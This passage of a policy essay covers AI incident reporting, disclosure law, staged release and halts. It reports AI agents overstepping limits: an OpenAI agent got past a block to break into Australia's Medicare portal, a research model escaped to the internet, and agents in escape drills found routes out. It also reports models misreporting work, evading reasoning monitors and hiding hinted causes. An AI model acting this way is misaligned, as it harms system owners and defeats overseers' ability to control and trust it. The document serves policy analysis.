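People can ask why an AI system made a decision only if they know it was involved. Article 26 of the AI Act will therefore require deployers to tell people when certain high-risk systems make, or help to make, decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

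The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. To do that, the cardiac patient needs to know only that software moved his operation to tomorrow because he is listed as stable in a code from Friday, and that a member of staff can review the change now. With these facts, he can reply that he got worse on Sunday, information the agent did not have, whereas a technical description of the model would not help him do this.

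The patient also needs these facts before his theatre slot goes to somebody else. Article 86 sets no deadline, and an explanation that arrives a month later could support a complaint or a lawsuit but not restore his place on the list. He may not have the right to an explanation, because it covers only high-risk systems and the agent may not be one. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this restriction and the right's overlap with data protection law may limit its practical effect.

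Data protection law may help the patient more. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of significant decisions that software makes on its own. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the phone company's customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The hospital's agent acts alone, so the same right could cover the cardiac patient. He might lose it if a manager had to approve each change, even if she barely looked at each one.

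### What the regulator learns afterwards

Under *Article 73*, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act's definition, quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), covers harm that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly". The word "indirectly" matters for the hospital because the agent would harm the patient by delaying the operation that could save him.

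*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) says the threshold for serious incidents is hard to apply uniformly. If a patient dies during a delay, one hospital may blame the agent and another the illness. If the agent counts as a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental rights breaches, and the death would come under the separate reporting rules for medical devices.

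A useful report to the regulator would include which version of the agent the hospital used, what the agent did, what harm followed and what staff think caused it. The regulator does not need the patient's name. With the report, it can warn other hospitals that use the same agent and order the software firm to correct it.

Such reports are most valuable for rare faults. Suppose 100 hospitals use the agent, and a fault harms one patient at each hospital every five years on average. In any year, a hospital has an 82% chance of seeing no case. Across all 100 hospitals there are about 20 cases a year, so if hospitals reported them all, the regulator would receive a report about every 18 days. If staff recognise the agent's role in only one case in ten, it would receive one about every six months.

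### Combining what different people know

Disclosure can make a failure foreseeable to people who could not have foreseen it alone. For example, it could combine the nurses' knowledge that a code is out of date with the engineers' knowledge that the agent relies on codes. The patient can contribute too, because he may know about a change in his condition before anyone records it.

Somebody still has to put the facts together. If the software firm mentions urgency codes in a manual that only the purchasing department reads, the information reaches the hospital but not the nurses.

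Disclosure cannot reveal what nobody knows. If the AI company and the software firm published everything they knew, an alert reader might notice that nobody had tested how the agent handles an "urgent" letter with a "routine" code. Someone would still have to run that test or check whether unread logs already contain the answer. Sharing the logs would give more people a chance to find it.

### Reporting laws compared

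Three US states have passed laws on reporting incidents that involve the most powerful AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act sets its reporting rules in *Section 1422* (2026) of the state's business law. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its deadlines are listed in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, and its starting date is listed by Digital Policy Alert.

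| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who sees it | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Supply of a high-risk system | With the system | Deployer | No; from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Request from a person significantly affected by a decision | None stated | That person | Formally, since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider, in some cases the deployer | Serious incident that the system caused or is reasonably likely to have caused | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or critical infrastructure | National authority, which informs the Commission | Formally, since August 2026 |
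| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency office, which may inform other American officials | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Finding, or reasonable belief, that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State oversight office, which may inform other government bodies | From January 2027 |
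| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for some incidents | State emergency agency and Attorney General | From January 2027 |

Articles 73 and 86 of the AI Act may have little effect yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act became generally applicable in August 2026. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists the rules that classify systems as high-risk among the postponed parts. Until those rules apply, a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

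Draft EU guidance would also require some deployers to report. According to the law firm Freshfields, a hospital that cannot get an answer from the software company within 24 hours would have to take over that company's reporting duties.

The American laws require faster reporting but cover much less. In California, a "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The cardiac patient's death would probably not qualify. The hospital is not a frontier developer, and neither is the software firm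 unless it also trains frontier models. An agent that follows an old code is also not obviously out of control.

SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk". A developer could therefore argue that harm nobody could have foreseen does not count as harm from a catastrophic risk, although the developer might still have to report a loss of control. This restriction is odd in a reporting law, because regulators can learn the most from incidents that nobody expected.

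New York's trigger for incident reports is stricter than California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that California requires a report only once an incident has definitely occurred, whereas New York's 72-hour period also starts when the developer has reason to believe that one has. A developer in New York therefore cannot wait for an investigation to finish before reporting.

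Official figures on incidents filed in 2026 may take some time to appear, because California does not have to produce its first summary before 2027 and New York's is due from 2028. The nearest figure comes from Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, which reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. These notices are different from reports to regulators, and the figure does not show how many of the incidents, if any, OpenAI had to report to a regulator.

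### The Medicare portal incident

One of those organisations was Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into Medicare's statistics portal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent found a workaround after being blocked from certain information. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, some of which were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

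The delays are better documented than in most incidents, because the government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The following table uses Australian dates, mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent broke into the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident during a review of past runs | 54 |
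| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 29 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff saw the email | 1 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national security officials learned of it | 8 |
| 24 September | The government told the public | 5 |
| 6 October | A parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI | 12 |

OpenAI recorded the incident 54 days after the break-in and sent its email on day 83. The 12 August entry gives only the latest possible date of discovery, so OpenAI may have discovered the incident somewhat earlier and waited longer to report it.

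Better monitoring of OpenAI's agents or of the portal could have shortened the delay in detection, but a reporting deadline could not have, because it is counted from when somebody discovers the incident. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have become known without the company's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would also examine why its own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

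Searching for incidents after the fact is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents. An earlier disclosure seems to have helped it find the Australian breaches. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found them in a review that followed the revelations about its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

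The delay in notification is easier to blame on a lack of rules. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to know more before it contacted those affected, and had since learned that it was better to share partial information. Article 73 already allows an incomplete first report, and the California and New York laws allow developers to amend theirs. If OpenAI had been required to notify those affected within 72 hours of 12 August, Services Australia would have been told by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it was. With a 15-day limit, it would have been told 14 days sooner.

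None of the six duties in the earlier table seems to have required this notice. The agent was an internal research tool, not a high-risk system on the EU market. California's law, SB 53, was in force, but the breach caused no death, injury or catastrophe, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. The laws of New York and Illinois had not taken effect, and their definitions are similar to California's. Even a report to California might not have reached the Australian government, because SB 53 lists state and federal recipients but no foreign governments.

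Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. To cover a case like this one, the rules would have to include unauthorised access that injures nobody and specify who receives the reports. OpenAI emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, where its message went unread for about 36 hours.

A legal duty also does not guarantee prompt reports. Services Australia must notify Australia's privacy regulator of certain data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports a federal audit of 165 such notifications between 2018–19 and 2024–25. The agency submitted 117 of them (71%) at least 50 days after it learned of the breach, longer than OpenAI's 29 days.

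### What disclosers leave out

Organisations choose what to disclose and how to describe it. Epic's accuracy figure for its sepsis model depended on its use of billing codes. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that its model had identified a "security vulnerability", and mentioned that the model had read internal files. Four days later, the agency's security chief was still telling colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". The news might have reached the prime minister sooner if the email's subject line had said that OpenAI's agent had broken into the agency's server.

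SB 53 addresses part of this problem by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, making developers keep unredacted versions of published documents for five years, and protecting employees who report dangers. Illinois adds independent audits. An auditor can notice what a company has omitted, as long as the company cannot restrict what the auditor examines.

### Explanations that do not match the decision

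An agent's explanation may also be inaccurate. A language model generates its stated reasons in much the same way as any other text, and they need not match what determined its choice. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by slipping hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. In cases where the model changed its answer to follow the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but the test shows that a fluent explanation can omit the decisive factor.

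The hospital can check the log to see which code the agent received, rather than rely on the agent's own account. It can then rerun the morning's list 20 times with Friday's code and 20 times with the correct one. If the agent postpones the patient in 18 of the runs with Friday's code and only one of the runs with the correct code, Friday's code almost certainly caused the postponement. Staff can tell the patient this without understanding the model's internal workings. The method works less well when several causes interact or when the hospital cannot recreate that morning's conditions.

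### Overloaded readers

Many people do not read what organisations disclose to them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network, and 74% skipped the privacy policy. The terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this.

Shortening notices helps, but telling people only what they can use helps more. A student who wants to join a social network can do little about its terms except decline them, so she has little reason to read them. A patient who can still get his operation today has a strong reason to read a two-sentence message about it. A regulator can read much longer documents if it has enough staff and the documents follow a standard format that lets it compare them.

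### Evidence that disclosure changes behaviour

Public disclosure can make AI companies improve their products even when users do not read it. In 2018 a study called *Gender Shades* published the error rates of three companies' software for identifying a person's gender from a photograph. The software did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the companies' new versions and added two companies that the earlier study had not named:

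| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved a great deal within months, and the other two, Amazon and Kairos, still had higher error rates than any of them. This suggests that publicity worked, although Amazon and Kairos might have done worse anyway, and the named companies might already have been about to improve. Both tests also used the same set of photographs, so companies could have tuned their software to it. Disclosure suited this case because outsiders could easily measure the problem and the companies could fix it, whereas a hospital's scheduling errors are much harder for outsiders to measure.

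### Performing for the measure

Disclosure can also change behaviour for the worse. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of surgeons and hospitals for heart bypass operations. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly heart patients in these states with those elsewhere, before and after publication. Surgery shifted towards healthier patients, who were less likely to die and raise a surgeon's published death rate. Sicker patients had worse outcomes, and the researchers concluded that publication did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

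The published figures were adjusted for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could probably see risks that the adjustment missed. If a regulator published how many urgent patients each hospital's agent postponed, a hospital could similarly improve its figure by coding fewer patients as urgent. The regulator could make this harder by also publishing deaths on the waiting list and by having clinicians check a random sample of codes. It could also collect some figures without announcing which ones it will use to compare hospitals.

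### Secrecy

Companies and governments have some good reasons to keep incident reports confidential. If OpenAI had published details of the Medicare portal's weakness on 12 August, other attackers could have used it before Services Australia could respond. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests partly because disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Companies are probably also more candid when their competitors and customers cannot read their reports.

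But this confidentiality has no end date. CalMatters (2025) notes that even state legislators may receive California's reports with alleged trade secrets removed. The annual summary will combine and anonymise incidents, so a hospital may learn from it that five incidents occurred, but not whether any involved the model its agent runs on.

Security concerns usually justify delaying disclosure rather than refusing it. A regulator could warn the organisations at risk immediately, publish the type of failure once they have fixed it, and withhold the technical details for longer. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in the Austrian credit case. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The cardiac patient's family is unlikely to need anything a competitor could use, since they mainly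 want to know which code the agent read and why nobody had updated it.

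## Limiting harm without predicting the failure

Testing, monitoring and disclosure work only if somebody notices how an AI system goes wrong. Other safeguards limit the damage whatever the cause. If a hospital does not let its scheduling agent postpone heart patients, the agent cannot delay a heart operation, even through a fault that nobody foresaw. But the agent also does less useful work.

### Exposure

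If harmful decisions happen at a steady rate, four factors determine how much harm a system does before someone stops it:

expected harm before a stop = decisions per day × share harmful × harm per case × days until halted

Suppose the hospital's agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, 0.1% of them are serious errors, and each error costs an average of €2,000 (an invented figure). If errors come to light weeks later, so it takes 26 days to halt the agent, the expected harm is 1,000 × 0.001 × €2,000 × 26, or €52,000, and halving any one of these four factors would halve it.

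The share of harmful decisions is usually the hardest factor to know in advance, and a new fault can change it suddenly. The hospital has more control over the other three factors, which make up the agent's exposure. Exposure is the number and importance of the decisions the agent can make before someone can stop it. If an unknown fault makes harmful decisions ten times as common, a hospital that has already cut exposure to a tenth of its original level suffers no more harm than it expected before the cut.

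| Measure | In the hospital | Factor it mainly reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent cannot postpone heart patients | Harm per case | Staff decide these cases |
| Reversible actions | A postponed patient's theatre stays free for 30 minutes | Harm per case | Idle theatre time |
| Staged release | The agent starts with 5% of decisions | Decisions per day | Slower learning and later benefits |
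| Automatic halts | The agent stops if staff reverse five of its changes in an hour | Days until halted | False alarms |
| Fallback to people | Trained schedulers can take over within an hour | Days until halted, because managers hesitate less | Staff time and practice |
| Spare capacity | One theatre stays free for emergencies | Harm per case | An idle theatre |

Whether a permission prevents harm depends on its details. A rule against postponing anyone coded as urgent would not have helped the cardiac patient, because his code was out of date. Requiring a manager's approval to postpone any heart patient would have protected him, as long as the rule identified heart patients by their ward or planned operation rather than by the code the agent had wrongly relied on.

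The AI Security Institute could have narrowed the agents' permissions in its 2026 test. If the testers had copied the tools the agents needed into the simulation and closed the internet connection, they would probably have prevented the attack on a public software project without having to predict which project an agent would choose. But isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

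### When one decision can be catastrophic

The formula gives an average, which is a poor guide when a single decision can cause a disaster. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a faulty AI system releasing untreated waste from a wastewater plant, which harms people and marine life. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and that one in 10 million causes €1 billion of damage. The expected harm is €100,000 a day, but the plant has a 99.7% chance of avoiding a disaster in any given month.

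A monitor that counts disasters detects nothing until the first one, and halting the system then is too late to prevent it. Staged release makes a disaster less likely in any given year but gives the plant's operators almost no information about it. Safeguards that work before the decision takes effect are better. For example, the operators could fit a valve that the system cannot open, or require an engineer's approval each time.

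The formula also underestimates harm that spreads, because it counts every day as equally harmful. When harm spreads, a halt on day ten may prevent far less than half of what a halt on day five would have prevented.

### Staged release

Suppose the hospital first gives the agent 50 randomly chosen decisions a day, or 5% of the total. Serious errors fall from one a day to one every 20 days. But the hospital must observe 3,000 decisions without a serious error before it can rule out a rate above 0.1%, and that now takes 60 days instead of three.

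A slow start limits harm because errors take time to come to light. It does not by itself reduce the number of serious errors in 3,000 decisions, which averages three at either speed. If staff discover errors three weeks later, an agent that handles all decisions makes about 21 more serious errors before anyone learns of those from its first day, compared with about one more for an agent that handles 5%.

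A slow start also makes a trial more likely to include rare bad days. A three-day trial of the full system would probably miss a faulty data feed that causes 20 errors on one day in 20. In a 60-day trial at 5% of full scale, each bad day would produce one error on average, and the chance of seeing at least one error during the trial would be about 86%.

However, some problems appear only at full scale. Surgeons have little reason to inflate their urgency codes when the agent handles one decision in 20, and Waymo's confirmation requests caused no backlog in small power cuts. The hospital should therefore increase the agent's share of decisions in steps, perhaps to 20% and then 50%, and check the results after each one. It should also keep choosing cases at random, because a trial limited to knee operations would reveal little about emergencies.

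Regulators run a version of staged release called a regulatory sandbox, in which firms try out new products under supervision. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes sandboxes as a way to find risks that prediction and audits miss. Applications to the AI testing programmes of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority rose by roughly 50% in a year, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The applications included several trials of agents that make payments. Because firms apply voluntarily, a sandbox may miss the least careful ones.

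### Handing the work back to people

A halt is useful only if people can take over the work. Scheduling by hand at two minutes a decision would take four or five people working eight-hour shifts. If the hospital's schedulers have moved to other jobs or lost the skill, stopping the agent could harm more patients than leaving it on.

The hospital could permanently leave a random 5% of decisions to people. This would take 100 minutes a day, keep a few people in practice, and give the hospital an up-to-date baseline for judging the agent. If the agent were halted, those few people could not take over every decision at once, but they could leave the existing schedule in place, decide only the emergencies, and use the spare theatre for patients who cannot wait.

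A drill is the simplest way to test this. The hospital could switch the agent off on an ordinary weekday, with extra staff standing by, and measure how long urgent patients wait.

### Evidence from trading halts

American stock exchanges introduced automatic market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. These halts apply whatever the cause of the fall. The first threshold was still 10% on 6 May 2010, and that day's crash did not trigger a market-wide halt. Regulators later lowered the threshold.

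A 7% fall in the index halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and other market firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. But these firms had helped to run the system they were judging, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without the halts. The index still closed more than 7% down on three of the four days, so the halts did not reverse the falls, but it never reached the 13% threshold.

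China had a much worse experience in January 2016. Its new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day at 7%. On both 4 and 7 January, the fall reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming, and the regulator suspended the rules after four trading days. A likely explanation is that the two thresholds were so close together that investors rushed to sell before the market closed.

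These cases suggest that a halt can give people time to respond with little disruption, but that a badly chosen threshold can provoke the behaviour it is meant to stop. In a hospital, for example, if surgeons know that the agent will stop after five reversals in an hour, and that only emergencies will then get a theatre, some may hurry to recode their patients as emergencies after the fourth reversal.

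### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. People can easily change a technology early on, before they know its effects, but by the time they know them, changing it has become expensive and difficult. In the agent's first week, the hospital can remove it in an afternoon but has no evidence about whether it should. Two years later the hospital has plenty of evidence, but its wards, software and staffing all depend on the agent.

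Paz similarly thinks the timing of regulation matters as much as its content, because market dominance, infrastructure and institutional routines can become impossible to reverse.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that remain easy to correct. Staged release and schedulers who stay in practice both help, because the hospital learns about the agent while it can still do without it. They do not remove the dilemma, because some effects appear only after everyone depends on the technology.

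### Precaution and the cost of delay

The precautionary principle favours acting before a risk is proven. As Kolt and colleagues explain, it often requires anyone proposing a risky activity to prove first that it is safe. Critics object that this sacrifices the benefits of new technology and fails a cost-benefit analysis.

The hospital's choice between a fast and a slow launch illustrates the objection. Suppose its human schedulers make two serious errors a day. The agent is either good, making one serious error a day at full scale, or bad, making ten. The hospital judges the agent on 3,000 of its decisions, and errors come to light three weeks later, so it can judge the agent after 24 days if it launches at full scale and after 81 days if it starts at 5%.

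| | Cost or benefit of the slow launch |
|---|---|
| The agent is good | About 77 more serious errors, because people make decisions that the agent would have made better |
| The agent is bad | About 160 fewer serious errors |

On these figures, the slow launch is better only if the hospital thinks the chance that the agent is bad is above about one in three. Delay also harms patients, but they are harder to notice because nobody connects their injuries with the decision to wait. The hospital can reduce the harm from both delay and a bad agent by increasing the agent's share as results come in.

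Kolt and colleagues reply that the comparison changes when harm spreads. Suppose a fault affects one patient on the first day, and the number of new patients affected doubles each day. Stopping the system after five days leaves 31 people affected, and stopping after ten leaves 1,023. Waiting the extra five days for better evidence multiplies the harm by 33, while stopping earlier means only five more days without the system. In such cases, a comparison of costs and benefits can itself support precaution.

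This reply is convincing for failures that spread, such as a fault in trading software that sets off other firms' software. It gives less support to an early halt at a single hospital, where errors accumulate at about one a day. Kolt and colleagues accept that researchers still need to work out where the argument applies. They also say that the harms of early action are often additive, but this may not hold when many organisations depend on one model. Switching the model off at 100 hospitals at once could overload the few people who know how to schedule by hand, and the hospitals could not send patients to one another.

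### Three principles for regulators

Kolt and colleagues propose three principles for governing AI under deep uncertainty. The first is that regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale. They argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken as evidence accumulates, because by then the intervention may come too late to work. They compare this with border closures, which do most good before a disease has spread. They doubt that people can supervise every user of a trading tool that thousands of firms have adopted, and think automated oversight may become necessary despite its risks.

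The argument about timing is sound if the harm spreads and an early measure can contain it. But a regulator that acts on every early sign will stop many harmless systems, so it should prefer measures that are easy to lift, such as a temporary limit on the number of decisions a system can make.

The second principle is that rules should adapt to new information. Kolt and colleagues find that four prominent frameworks, including the EU AI Act, each allow their rules to be changed, but none specifies what information would lead to a change. They see advantages in leaving this open, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every situation. However, a rule that is easy to strengthen may also be easy to weaken. President Trump revoked one of the four frameworks, a 2023 American executive order, in January 2025. A rule that adapts to evidence should therefore specify at least who reviews it, when,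 and which figures they must consider.

The third principle is that regulators should accept a lower standard of evidence for complex systems. For example, they could tighten safety standards after interim results from red teaming without waiting for a precise probability of harm. This is the most useful of the three principles because an organisation can set a numerical threshold for acting and calculate how often it would act wrongly. Suppose a clinician reviews the agent's first 300 decisions, and the hospital stops the agent if she finds two or more serious errors. If errors are independent, an agent with a 0.1% error rate has a 4% chance of being stopped wrongly, while an agent with a 1% error rate has an 80% chance of being stopped. The hospital can then decide whether a 4% chance of a wrong stop is acceptable.

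### Stress tests in British finance

A stress test checks whether an organisation can carry on after an assumed failure. The cause need not be realistic in every detail, because the test measures spare capacity and the ability to recover. Reed and colleagues report that in January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of British MPs, recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of the year.

Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England has since announced that its 2027 test of how financial firms cope with cyberattacks and service disruption will include a scenario involving the most advanced AI models. The test will examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond and restore their services. The Bank scheduled a separate exercise for December 2026 on how the authorities would coordinate if several such incidents happened at once.

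This covers only some of the danger. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank's officials also worry that trading agents will respond to a shock in similar ways and amplify it. A test of this herding would have to include many firms at once. In October, the Bank was considering AI as one of several options for its next system-wide exercise, but no decision had become public by the end of November.

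The gap may be tolerable for now because few firms seem to let agents act alone. Legal 500 describes a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The results describe only those firms. This could also change quickly, since firms can remove human approval from an agent they already use.

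### Critical third parties

Even a bank with good fallback plans may struggle if its supplier fails and every other bank is looking for a replacement. British law allows the Treasury to designate such a supplier as a critical third party, which puts it under the joint supervision of three financial regulators. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. These businesses must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026).

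Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury designated five suppliers of financial technology and data on 17 November, bringing the number of critical third parties to nine. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their role in finance grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

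The existing designations may still cover some AI models, because Google and Microsoft offer models through their clouds. But regulators oversee only those of a company's services that matter to the whole financial system. The rules also focus on keeping services running, and a shared model could wrongly refuse loans at 100 banks without interrupting service.

The Bank of England warned in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* that AI is making financial firms more interconnected through common technologies and providers. But its governor, Andrew Bailey, thinks understanding, testing and "credible points of intervention" must come before regulation, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. This order is reasonable if the tests follow soon, but it exposes the Bank to Collingridge's dilemma because firms will keep adopting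 agents in the meantime.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the pause began on 20 September.

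OpenAI decided when to stop training and when to resume it. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these faults, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training with internet access blocked.

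The pause is a good example of stopping without a full diagnosis. OpenAI knew about one configuration error when it stopped, and it found other routes out only because it used the pause to look for them. It also narrowed the models' permissions, which should protect against some routes that its search missed. The search does not prove that no routes remain, and OpenAI claimed only that it had found none to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

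Outsiders had little chance to check the decision to resume training. OpenAI announced it on 23 October, more than three weeks after training had restarted. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

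### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. These are serious faults in an agent, because a scheduling agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work would defeat two of the hospital's safeguards at once.

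OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before the stock market debut of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. This suggests that a longer delay might have been expensive, though it does not prove that OpenAI hurried.

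The published results on what the delay achieved are mixed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the new model and a companion called Sol. Both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version before the shelved one, on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles in reports on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning.

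The new model may still be better than GPT-6.1 Astra, since these comparisons are with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. However, OpenAI held GPT-6.1 back partly because of problems with honest reporting, and on one measure of honest reporting the new model did worse than a model already on the market. OpenAI never published a score that a new version had to reach, so outsiders cannot tell whether it fixed the fault or changed the standard.

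### Voluntary and enforceable stops

Regulators can also order a company to suspend a system. Reed and colleagues describe how Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 because its answers included personal data without a legal basis. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after making changes the authority had demanded.

| Stop | Trigger | Who decides | Condition for resuming |
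|---|---|---|---|
| American trading halt | The S&P 500 falls 7% | Exchanges, under a rule fixed in advance | 15 minutes pass |
| Italy's ChatGPT ban, 2023 | Unlawful use of personal data | Data protection authority | OpenAI meets the authority's demands |
| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | A model reaches the internet | OpenAI | OpenAI is satisfied with its repairs |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | The model does not reliably stay within its authorisation | OpenAI | OpenAI considers a later version good enough |

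A voluntary stop can be quicker and better informed than one ordered by a regulator. The Italian authority could study ChatGPT's answers like any other user, but no regulator could have seen a configuration error inside OpenAI's research systems. A company can also stop because its engineers are uneasy, without having to prove anything to a court.

A voluntary stop is weak because the company that pays for the delay also decides when it ends. Its competitors can carry on, and a less careful company need not stop at all. An enforceable rule also binds companies that would not stop voluntarily, so a careful company falls less far behind by obeying it. But a regulator with poor information may stop the wrong system or act too late, and companies may disclose less if each disclosure could lead to a ban.

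A law could combine the two by defining the trigger in advance and leaving the first step to the company. It could require a developer to pause training whenever a model leaves its restricted environment, and to tell the regulator the same day. Training would resume only after independent evaluators had checked the repairs. Under this rule, OpenAI's 11-day pause would have lasted until the evaluators finished.
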